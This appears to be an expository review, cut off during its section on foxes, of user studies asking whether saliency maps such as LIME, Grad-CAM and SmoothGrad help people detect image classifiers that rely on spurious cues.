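# Do saliency maps help people detect biased models? Evidence from user studies

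## What saliency maps show and how their usefulness is tested

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that shows how much each region influenced a machine-learning model's output. The models are mostly image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture and return a score for each label on a fixed list; the label with the highest score is the prediction. Most of these classifiers are deep neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about why one picture was labeled "nurse" and another "doctor". A saliency map partly makes up for this, usually with a heatmap that is bright where the pixels mattered to the score and dark where they did not. The procedure that computes the map is called an attribution method.

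Developers of attribution methods have long presented them as a way to catch models that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Whether people can use a saliency map to do this depends on the people as well as the model, and since 2016 researchers have tested it in controlled experiments with human participants.

### Spurious cues and biased models

A classifier trained on labelled images learns to use whatever features predict the label, whether or not they are relevant to the task. A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A biased model is one whose decisions depend on a spurious cue. In this usage, "bias" includes social prejudice as well as reliance on something like a watermark.

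For *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Saliency maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles, which it had learned to do because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers put more male nurses and female doctors into the training set, without changing its size, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced set of test images. The result is encouraging, but the people who read the maps had built the system and already knew that something was wrong with it.

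Testing a model's accuracy often fails to reveal this sort of fault, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. One of the words it used was "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

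### How attribution methods compute a map

The model gives an image $x$ a score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. Some attribution methods use derivatives of this score, which they compute from the network's internals. Others use only the network's inputs and outputs, covering parts of the image and recording how the score changes.

The plain gradient is the simplest of the derivative methods. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would measure its importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore took, for each pixel $i$, the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels $k$:

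$$M_i = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}} \right|$$

Bright pixels in this map show where a tiny change to the image would change the score a lot. These maps are quick to compute, but they tend to have isolated bright dots in places that make no sense to a person.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced some of the speckle to derivatives that swing sharply between images no human could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map $M$ for each noisy copy, and average:

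$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well in their trials, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because they had no known correct map for comparison, and they acknowledged that the speckle might be accurate if the network does depend on scattered pixels. A smoother map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

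Gradients also have a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance at all, although the input is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for photographs, typically an all-black image) and adds up the derivatives along the straight line from there to the real image:

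$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an importance of 1, which equals the change in output. Likewise, the importances over a whole image always sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

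The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ can hide biases. If a pixel is as black as the baseline, the factor is zero, so the pixel gets zero importance even if the network relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem with other methods that multiply by pixel values, which never highlight a black ball on a white background. If the doctor–nurse network had relied on black hair, a map of this kind could have failed to highlight the hair.

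Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed, gives up fine detail. It applies to convolutional networks, whose later layers hold a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average derivative of the class score over the $Z$ cells of that grid. It then adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

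$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In the networks they used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. When the grid is stretched over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. This produces a blurry blob that is easy to take in at a glance but too coarse to separate an earring from the hair next to it.

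Occlusion measures saliency without derivatives, by sliding a grey square across the image and recording how far the score falls at each position. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to test whether a network recognises an object or only its surroundings. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the score for "pomeranian" and changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball".

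The example below uses invented scores to show the arithmetic for an image cut into four patches. A biased doctor–nurse model labels the image "nurse".

| Covered patch | "Nurse" score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Top left (face and hair) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Top right (wall) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Bottom left (tunic and stethoscope) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bottom right (clipboard) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

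The last column is the saliency map. It highlights the top-left patch, so a viewer who knows that hair has nothing to do with nursing can conclude that the model is relying on an irrelevant cue. Now suppose the hair spreads across both upper patches and the model needs to see only one of them. Covering either patch alone lowers the score by just 0.02, to 0.88, while covering both would lower it to 0.30. Because the map shows the effect of covering one patch at a time, it is nearly blank even though the hair drives the decision.

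LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, partly avoids this by covering several parts at once. It divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels, and makes many altered copies in which a random selection of segments is grey. It runs the classifier $f$ on each altered copy $z$, and then fits a weighted sum to the results:

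$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \big( f(z) - w \cdot z' \big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

The vector $z'$ contains a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each grey one, $D$ is the distance between the original and the altered copy, and $\pi_x$ makes copies close to the original count for more. The fitted weights $w$ are the importances, and LIME keeps only a limited number of them so that a person can understand them. In the example of the spreading hair, if the lower patches are left unaltered and all four combinations of the upper patches count equally, the fit gives each upper patch a weight of 0.30. Making lightly altered copies count for more, as LIME does, would lower that figure somewhat, but the hair would still show on the map.

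LIME's results depend heavily on how the image is divided into segments, because LIME cannot give different weights to two things inside one segment. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, treats the choice of segmentation as its main variable. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) raises a separate objection to the grey patches used in both LIME and occlusion. The altered images are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so a drop in the score may partly reflect how unusual the image looks.

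These procedures can produce quite different maps for the same decision. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images, the two rankings of image regions had a correlation of only 0.254. All the maps mark locations in the image. In the four-patch example, the bright patch contains hair, a face, skin and perhaps a pair of glasses, and the viewer has to hypothesize which of these the model uses. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) explains this limitation by distinguishing the location a model uses from what it detects there.

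### Four kinds of human test

Automated scores can measure a saliency map's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what influences the model's output, but they don't measure how people interpret the map. Researchers have used experiments with people to study four kinds of questions, and the answers are relevant to bias detection in different ways.

In some experiments, participants rate how much they trust the model or whether it is ready for use. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in a model. Bias detection concerns trust in the model, because a biased model can still classify a given image correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues had 54 online workers compare two networks, one known to be better, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers rated the better network 1.27 points more reliable when they saw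 a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, and 1.00 when they saw an older kind of map. Both networks had given the same answers, so the preference must have come from the maps.

The workers may have noticed a sensible strategy in the maps, or they may have liked the tidier picture, which a biased model can also produce. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, notes that saliency maps often raised people's stated trust without improving how well people and model performed together. Asking participants about deployment is closer to the decision people make in practice, and it is much more informative if participants also judge an unbiased model. Without one, the experimenter can't count false alarms, which are judgements that a model relies on a cue when it does not.

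In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output on new images instead of giving their opinions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) builds a full protocol around this task. Participants first study a set of images, each with the model's prediction and a saliency map. They then see new images without maps and predict the model's answers. The new images must come without maps because a map can give away the model's answer for its own image, so a participant could score well without learning anything about the model in general. Participants never see the true labels, and their predictions count as correct if they match the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

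A second group, the baseline condition, studies the same images and predictions without maps. A third group sees a control map, computed from the image alone without the model, which shows whether any overlay that directs the eye would have had the same effect. Different people serve in each group, so nobody carries over what they learned in one condition to the next. The measure is the utility score. For participants who studied $K$ images it is

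$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

and Colin and colleagues combine the scores for several values of $K$ into one figure. If people reach 75% with maps and 60% without, the score is 1.25. The ratio has a ceiling that depends on the task: where the baseline group already reaches 90%, even perfect prediction yields no more than 1.11.

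Success at forward simulation is good evidence that people have learned a rule they can apply, but the test images determine whether it also shows that the rule involves the spurious cue. If every nurse in the test has long hair and every doctor has short hair, a participant who thinks the model recognises uniforms will score as well as one who has realised that it uses hair length. Their predictions will differ only on long-haired doctors and short-haired nurses. The test also doesn't measure whether participants object to the bias, since someone can predict a biased model perfectly without ever considering that it is unfit for use.

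The most direct approach is to ask participants which feature the model relies on. The experimenter must know the answer, so researchers often plant the cue themselves or, as in one study that Colin and colleagues discuss, generate images artificially to control which attributes bias the classifier. A correct answer is close to what people mean by detecting a bias, but the wording of the question can strongly influence the answers. Participants who see "hairstyle" on a checklist may not have thought of it themselves, while an open question also tests their vocabulary. Participants also guess, and some will name an obvious background whether or not they see a map. A high rate of correct answers is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline condition and an unbiased model for comparison.

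Finally, some experiments have people make a decision with the model's help, such as identifying a bird or reading an X-ray, and measure how often the final decision is right. Müller calls these image-focused tasks, as opposed to AI-focused tasks, where participants focus on the model. Many real users work this way, so the results are practically relevant. But these experiments test bias detection only indirectly, because the final decision doesn't show whether the participant noticed the cue. A participant may reject a biased model's wrong advice because they already knew the answer, or notice the cue on the map but follow the advice anyway because they don't know what to do about it. Images the model gets right are nearly useless for testing bias detection, because participants who trust the model still decide correctly.

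### What makes a bias task simple or complex

A task's difficulty depends only partly on the kind of question participants are asked. Müller points out that predicting a model's output can require participants to spot a bias in one study and to work out why a model confuses two similar classes in another. Fel concludes from user tests that saliency maps are sufficient to identify biases in simple contexts but ineffective in complex ones. Whether a context is simple depends on at least five properties of the cue and the situation, which can vary independently.

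- **Whether the cue is visible.** A person can see hair or a watermark. Other cues are changes to the pixels that a viewer would not notice even when looking straight at them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found explanations especially weak for cues they class as non-visible, such as a blurred background.
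- **Whether it occupies its own region.** A watermark sits in a corner, away from the object. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint. The tint is everywhere, so no segment can stand for it. A cue that lies on the object itself is awkward in another way, because the map then marks the very place where a sound model would look.
- **Whether it is easy to name.** "Hair" is a word everyone has. A slight difference in the texture of two surfaces may be plain to see and still hard to put into a rule that a person can remember and apply.
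- **Whether anyone suspects it in advance.** A person who knows that hairstyle might be a problem can check the maps for it. A blinded participant, who is not told which cue might be present, has to come up with the idea first.
- **Whether it appears in the images inspected.** A map can only mark what is in the picture. If a watermark occurs in 5% of images and someone looks at ten chosen at random, the chance of seeing none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ribeiro and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks a small, varied set of explained predictions to represent the model, which should help, though a rare cue may still slip through.

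The doctor–nurse model was easy to diagnose in almost every respect. Its cue was visible, had an everyday name and appeared in almost every picture, and the drop in accuracy had alerted the researchers to a problem. Only the cue's location made the problem harder to notice, since a model could reasonably rely on the face in a picture of a person. An experimenter can make the same model much harder to diagnose by not mentioning its accuracy and showing ten pictures in which everyone wears a surgical cap.

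## Two early experiments: snow behind wolves, and captions on images

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a biased model is an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. It appeared in the paper that introduced LIME, and Colin and colleagues credit that paper with the first evaluation of how useful explanations are to people. Soon afterwards, an experiment with captions on pictures gave nearly the opposite result.

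### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Google's pre-trained Inception network and fitted a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to the output of an early layer. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

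The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The researchers wanted people who were already familiar with spurious correlations. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students were then asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart.

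Next, the students saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. LIME's image explanations keep the segments that support the predicted class and turn the rest of the picture grey. For the husky that the classifier labelled a wolf, the visible segments were mostly snow. Three independent evaluators read the students' reasoning to decide who had identified the cue.

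| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a potential feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The share of students who named snow rose from 44% to 93%, and the share who trusted the classifier fell from 37% to 11%. At the end, only two students had not named snow but three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student who named snow still trusted it.

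### What the before-and-after comparison supports

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase in students naming snow. Ribeiro and colleagues report only the totals, but since only two students failed to name snow at the end, at most two can have dropped the idea, and between 13 and 15 must have adopted it. If changes of mind were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur about once in 400 experiments. Chance could more easily explain the fall in trust. Between seven and ten students lost trust and up to three may have gained it, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur by chance about once in 11 experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call the sample small.

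The order of the questions is a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. All the students answered first without explanations and then with them, so they had looked at the same ten photographs twice by the time they gave their second answers. Being asked the same question again may also have prompted some students to look for something they had missed. Colin and colleagues criticise a different study, on tabular data, for always showing people the same examples first without explanations and then with them, and the objection applies equally here. A second group of students who answered twice without explanations would have shown how many people notice the role of the snow just by looking longer.

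It may well have been more than a few, because the photographs made the answer almost obvious. The animal's species matched the prediction in eight of the ten pictures, while the background matched it in all ten. The two mistakes therefore pointed clearly to the background, and 12 students had named snow before they saw any explanation. A real model that relies on a spurious cue may rarely make such mistakes, and the person inspecting it may never see one.

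The experiment also had no control map, and greying out most of a photograph may by itself have drawn some students' attention to the background. Colin and colleagues later repeated the task with separate groups and a control map, and some attribution methods still helped, so the original finding was probably not just an artefact of its design. But we can't tell from the 2016 results how much of the improvement came from the information in the explanations.

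The fall in trust is hard to interpret because the students never judged a sound model. Someone who would distrust any classifier after seeing two errors in ten predictions would have given the right answer. 17 of the 27 students already distrusted this classifier before seeing the explanations.

A text experiment in the same paper did include a better model for comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one version of their newsgroup classifier on the original messages and another after removing many of the words that would not help on other texts. The cleaned version scored 88.6% on held-back messages, lower than the original, but on a new collection of religious and atheist websites it scored 69.0% against the original's 57.3%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side and chose the one they expected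 to do best in the real world. They were good at choosing the cleaned version, and general suspicion of classifiers would not have helped them, because they had to pick one. However, these explanations highlighted words, and a suspicious word is much easier to identify than a suspicious patch of an image.

The snow was a very easy spurious cue to spot. It filled the background, well away from the animal, and was easy to name. LIME's segments suit such a cue because large areas of similar pixels tend to form their own segments. The students also had the right training to recognise the problem. The result is good evidence that people with some expertise can use LIME to find a large, obvious cue that nobody has pointed out to them. It provides little evidence about smaller cues, or about models that rely on a cue only partly.

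### Captions on cabs, zebras and cucumbers

Partial reliance was central to the experiment by Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) in *TCAV* (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors; conference version 2018). TCAV is a concept-based explanation. It identifies which human-recognisable features matter to a model, not only where in the image they are. For example, it estimates how much the concept "striped" affects a network's zebra score. To check such estimates, the researchers needed networks for which they already knew what mattered.

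The caption experiment used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. The researchers trained four networks on versions of this collection with different amounts of caption noise. With 0% noise, a picture of a cab always had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. With 100% noise, the captions were useless for telling the classes apart.

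A network may not use a caption even when it is reliable, so the researchers tested all four networks on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have learned to recognise the object, whereas a collapse in accuracy meant it had depended on the caption. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, even when the caption had always been right in training. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture.

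Kim and colleagues describe this as an approximate ground truth. It is only approximate because accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify an image from the picture alone, not what it does when the picture and caption disagree, as with a cab captioned "cucumber". A network could recognise cabs without captions and still misclassify them when the caption is misleading.

The human experiment used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each of the 50 Mechanical Turk workers judged only one network. A worker completed six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and attribution method. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture was to the model and how important the caption was, each on a 10-point scale. The worker also rated their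 confidence on a 5-point scale. Altogether, the workers saw 60 different images and 120 different maps.

Workers who saw the maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance or chose the wrong one. For cabs, workers who judged the 0%-noise network rated the caption as more important, although that network relied mainly on the picture. This is essentially a false alarm, the error that the husky experiment could not detect. Workers who judged the 100%-noise network saw no clear difference, even though the captions in its training data were useless.

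Workers were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. In *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, slides about the work, Kim puts this more strongly, saying that people were very confident even when they were wrong. The comparison in the paper supports the narrower claim that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. That is still a serious problem in practice, because a person who misreads a map feels no less sure, and so has no cue to check it.

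### Why people misjudged a caption they could see

The workers had to decide which of two highlighted things mattered more, and a saliency map is poorly suited to that comparison. The students in the husky experiment only had to notice that snow was in the explanation. The workers did have an advantage, since they knew exactly which two things to compare and could see both, while the students had to think of snow themselves.

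The caption is much smaller than the picture, so viewers can't compare their total importance by eye. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caption covers 5% of an image with an average importance of 0.6 per pixel, while the picture covers the other 95% with an average of 0.1. The caption looks six times as bright, but its total importance is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, while the picture's is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, about three times as much. Even so, a compact row of bright letters is likely to make a stronger impression than a faint glow spread over a cab. These totals are also not always meaningful, because SmoothGrad's importances, unlike those of Integrated Gradients, need not add up to a change in the model's score.

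Kim and colleagues make a similar point with two pictures of cats. If the ears are brighter in one saliency map than in the other, it is unclear how to measure the difference or what anyone should do about it. Kim's slides also include a photograph of a person and a cash machine, which a network labels "cash machine". A viewer wants to know whether the person affected the label, and whether the same is true for other cash machines. The map shows only bright pixels scattered over both the person and the machine, and it applies only to that photograph.

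Whenever one attribution method led people to the right answer, the other did not. Both methods were explaining the same network, so at least some of the error came from the maps or the way they were displayed, not just from people misreading them. The 52% average also doesn't show that people were guessing, because it would be close to 50% if one method regularly led them to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. Some of the maps may therefore have been quite persuasive, and a user who saw only one would have had no way to know whether it was the misleading one.

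The experiment had no baseline condition, so it can't show whether the maps made people's judgements worse or simply failed to correct what they already assumed about captions. The comparison with TCAV was also uneven, because workers had to interpret the saliency maps, while the researchers compared TCAV's scores directly with the approximate ground truth. Adebayo and colleagues later included TCAV in their own study of whether people would deploy a biased model.

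### The reputation of saliency maps afterwards

The husky experiment encouraged a belief that people who can see a model's reasons will know whether to trust it. Even before the LIME paper appeared at its conference, O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* recommended explanations as an extra tool for deciding whether a model is trustworthy, because people often have good intuition that accuracy figures miss. By 2020 the claim had spread to saliency maps in general. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a common view that both novices and experts find the maps easy to interpret, and cites the LIME paper for the idea that they help people develop appropriate trust. It also notes that little work had evaluated the maps with actual users. The husky experiment was too narrow to support such a broad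 claim, since it tested one attribution method on one classifier and all its participants were machine-learning students.

The caption experiment, by contrast, made people more sceptical of saliency maps. Müller writes that later user studies severely dampened the great early hopes for these maps, and cites the caption experiment as evidence that people can misinterpret how relevant a feature is. The experiment also encouraged a search for explanations based on concepts. *CX-ToM* (2021) describes saliency-style maps as difficult for people to understand and TCAV as a first step towards friendlier explanations. But its evidence for this difficulty comes from a study of attention in text models. It also predicts that people will trust concept-based explanations more, but does not show that such explanations make people's judgements more accurate.

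## One test on three tasks: huskies and wolves, leaves, and foxes

The husky experiment and the caption experiment had different participants, questions, attribution methods and cues, so it is hard to say why explanations did well in one and badly in the other. Colin and colleagues removed most of these differences by running the same forward-simulation test on three tasks. In each task, participants tried to learn how a classifier sorted images into two classes. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another distinguished leaves from two plant families that few people could name. The third often confused two species of fox, for reasons that are hard to see in the photographs.

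### Groups, rounds and screening

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each of them $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. They used a practice session, a quiz and catch trials, which are questions that anyone paying attention should get right, to screen out careless participants. This left 242 people in the husky task, 240 in the leaf task and 241 in the fox task.

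Each task had eight groups of about 30 people, and nobody was in more than one group. Six of the groups saw saliency maps, each from a different attribution method: the plain gradient (which the paper calls "Saliency"), Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. The seventh group was the baseline, and the eighth saw the control map.

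In each of the experiment's three rounds, participants studied five training images with the model's predictions, plus the saliency maps if their group had them, and then predicted the model's answers for seven new images. That made 15 training images and 21 test questions in total. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would average 50% correct. Participants could look back at the training examples while answering, so their scores depended little on memory.

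Participants saw no maps during the test, because a map can reveal the model's answer. In the extreme case, a map that just colored the whole image red for "wolf" and blue for "husky" would let people score 100%. Some earlier forward-simulation experiments showed explanations at the test stage, so some of their participants' success may have come from such leaks. Withholding the maps makes the test stricter than some real uses, since a person auditing a model can keep looking at them.

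In the husky and fox tasks, Colin and colleagues chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants who simply named the animal would therefore match the model's answers only half the time, no better than guessing. If the model had been right on 90% of the images, they could have matched 90% of its answers without learning anything about it.

In the husky task, the errors also distinguished the two rules participants were most likely to try. The model labeled a wolf on grass "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf", so only the background reliably predicted its answers. A high score is therefore good evidence that participants had found the spurious cue or something closely tied to it. As in the 2016 experiment, however, the errors were also clues, and they helped the baseline group too.

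The control map marked the parts of each picture likely to attract attention. If overlays helped only by making people more engaged or careful, the control group should also have beaten the baseline. Its utility score was 0.95 on huskies, 1.02 on leaves and 0.94 on foxes, so the gains from real maps in the first two tasks must have come mostly from information about the model.

Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence for this is weak. The control group scored only three percentage points below the baseline on huskies, less than one test question per person, and slightly above it on leaves.

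### Calculating the utility score

The utility score compares a group's accuracy with that of the baseline condition in the same round. The table shows the calculation for Grad-CAM on huskies (the best result in the study) and for SmoothGrad on foxes.

| Round | Huskies: Grad-CAM | Huskies: baseline | Ratio | Foxes: SmoothGrad | Foxes: baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 | 50.3% | 58.8% | 0.86 |
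| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 | 55.0% | 62.2% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 | 61.4% | 58.8% | 1.04 |
| Utility score | | | **1.34** | | | **0.93** |

Colin and colleagues define the final score as the area under the curve of the three ratios, but simply averaging the ratios gives every published score to within about 0.01. A score of 1.34 means that people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted about 17 of the 21 test answers correctly, compared with 13 for people who had not. On foxes, people who had studied SmoothGrad maps got about one fewer answer right than the baseline group.

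The next table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three rounds, with the published utility score in parentheses. Bold marks the groups that did significantly better than the baseline condition.

| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | **84.8% (1.13)** | 60.0% (1.00) |
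| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | **83.4% (1.11)** | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0% (1.20)** | **85.0% (1.13)** | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5% (1.34)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | **74.9% (1.22)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |

Utility scores are not directly comparable between tasks because the highest possible score depends on the baseline. On leaves, even perfect accuracy in every round would give a score of only 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM achieved on huskies with 82.5% accuracy. For example, SmoothGrad scored higher on huskies (1.20) than on leaves (1.13), but it closed about a third of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy on huskies and about 40% on leaves.

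### Huskies and wolves: finding the background

For this task, Colin and colleagues used the same network as the 2016 experiment and similar photographs. They did not include LIME, so their study tests whether saliency maps in general can reveal the background rule.

The eight groups differed far more than would be expected by chance (F(7, 234) = 9.19, p < 0.001) in an analysis of variance, which compares variation between groups with variation within them. Colin and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs using Tukey's test, which sets a stricter standard because making many comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) all beat the baseline.

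After only five training images, people who had seen Grad-CAM's maps scored 22 percentage points higher than the baseline group, and they were still 21 points ahead in the last round. If every participant either knew the background rule and applied it perfectly or scored 50%, about a quarter of the baseline group and about two thirds of the Grad-CAM group would have known the rule. The true proportions may differ, because people can half-learn a rule or apply it carelessly.

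This result is firmer than the 2016 experiment's because the study used separate groups and a control map, and it extends the finding from machine-learning students to ordinary online workers. However, Colin and colleagues deliberately measured whether people understood the model and did not ask whether they trusted it, so the scores don't show whether anyone objected to the snow rule.

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 17 points higher than those who saw plain gradient maps for the same model. Grad-CAM's coarse blobs probably suit a cue as large as a snowy background, which scattered bright pixels can easily obscure. The plain gradient group's accuracy started at 53.9%, below the baseline, and rose to 73.3% by the third round. These participants may have needed more examples to make sense of the maps.

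### Leaves: learning an unfamiliar strategy

The second task had no planted bias. Its aim was to see whether explanations could teach laypeople a strategy that a model had discovered. Colin and colleagues used leaf images from two plant families, Betulaceae (which includes the birches) and Celastraceae (which includes the spindle trees). They chose these families because the overall shape of the leaf does not separate them, so participants had to find something subtler, such as the vein pattern or the leaf's edge. Paleobotanists face a similar problem when they identify plants.

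Saliency maps helped here too, although the overall differences were smaller (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < 0.001). The plain gradient (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) significantly beat the baseline. With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, people got about two more of the 21 answers right than people without maps.

This is encouraging for cues that are hard to describe, because the informative parts were on the leaf itself and most participants would have had no technical words for them. But participants only had to recognize what they had noticed in another picture, not describe it. The two families may also have looked quite different once people knew which part of the leaf to inspect.

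The leaf task measures knowledge of the model less cleanly than the husky task does. Colin and colleagues did not balance the model's right and wrong predictions here, because they did not expect laypeople to know any botany. If the model was usually right, participants could score well by learning to tell the plants apart, without knowing what the model was using. A map could have helped them do this just by drawing attention to a useful part of the leaf.

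The baseline group, which saw no maps, improved from 70.1% in the first round to 78.6% in the third, while the plain-gradient group went from 83.2% to 82.4%. The plain-gradient group's lead shrank from 13 points to 4, but the SmoothGrad group kept a lead of almost 8 points. At least some of the maps' benefit may have been faster learning, which would matter less to someone with time to study more examples.

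The plain gradient was one of the weakest methods on huskies and one of the strongest on leaves. A gradient map can mark fine details such as veins and leaf edges, which Grad-CAM's grid may blur. But the leaf results are too close together to support a ranking. Integrated Gradients reached statistical significance with 83.4%, while Grad-CAM and occlusion did not with 82.6%. A difference of less than one percentage point between groups of 30 is too small to show that Integrated Gradients works on leaves and the other two don't.

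For the same reason, the paper's claim that SmoothGrad was the most useful method needs some qualification. SmoothGrad was the only method that significantly beat the baseline on both huskies and leaves, but Grad-CAM did 8 points better on huskies and only about 2 points worse on leaves. Someone choosing a tool to look for spurious backgrounds has good reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

The published effect sizes also need care. Colin and colleagues report η², the share of the variation in scores that the groups account for, as 0.089 for huskies and 0.042 for leaves. In a simple comparison of groups, η² follows from the F value and the degrees of freedom within the groups:

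$$\eta^2 = \frac{7F}{7F + df}$$

This formula gives 0.216 for huskies and 0.115 for leaves, more than double the printed figures. The printed figures may also count the variation between each person's three rounds, which would make the groups' share smaller. The appendix reports no effect sizes that could confirm this. The differences in percentage points are easier to interpret and do not depend on which version of η² is right.

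### Foxes: no benefit from any map

For the third task, Colin and colleagues used ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. They wanted an ordinary model whose mistakes are hard to understand. They chose kit foxes and red foxes because the model confused the two often enough to provide as many wrong predictions as right ones.

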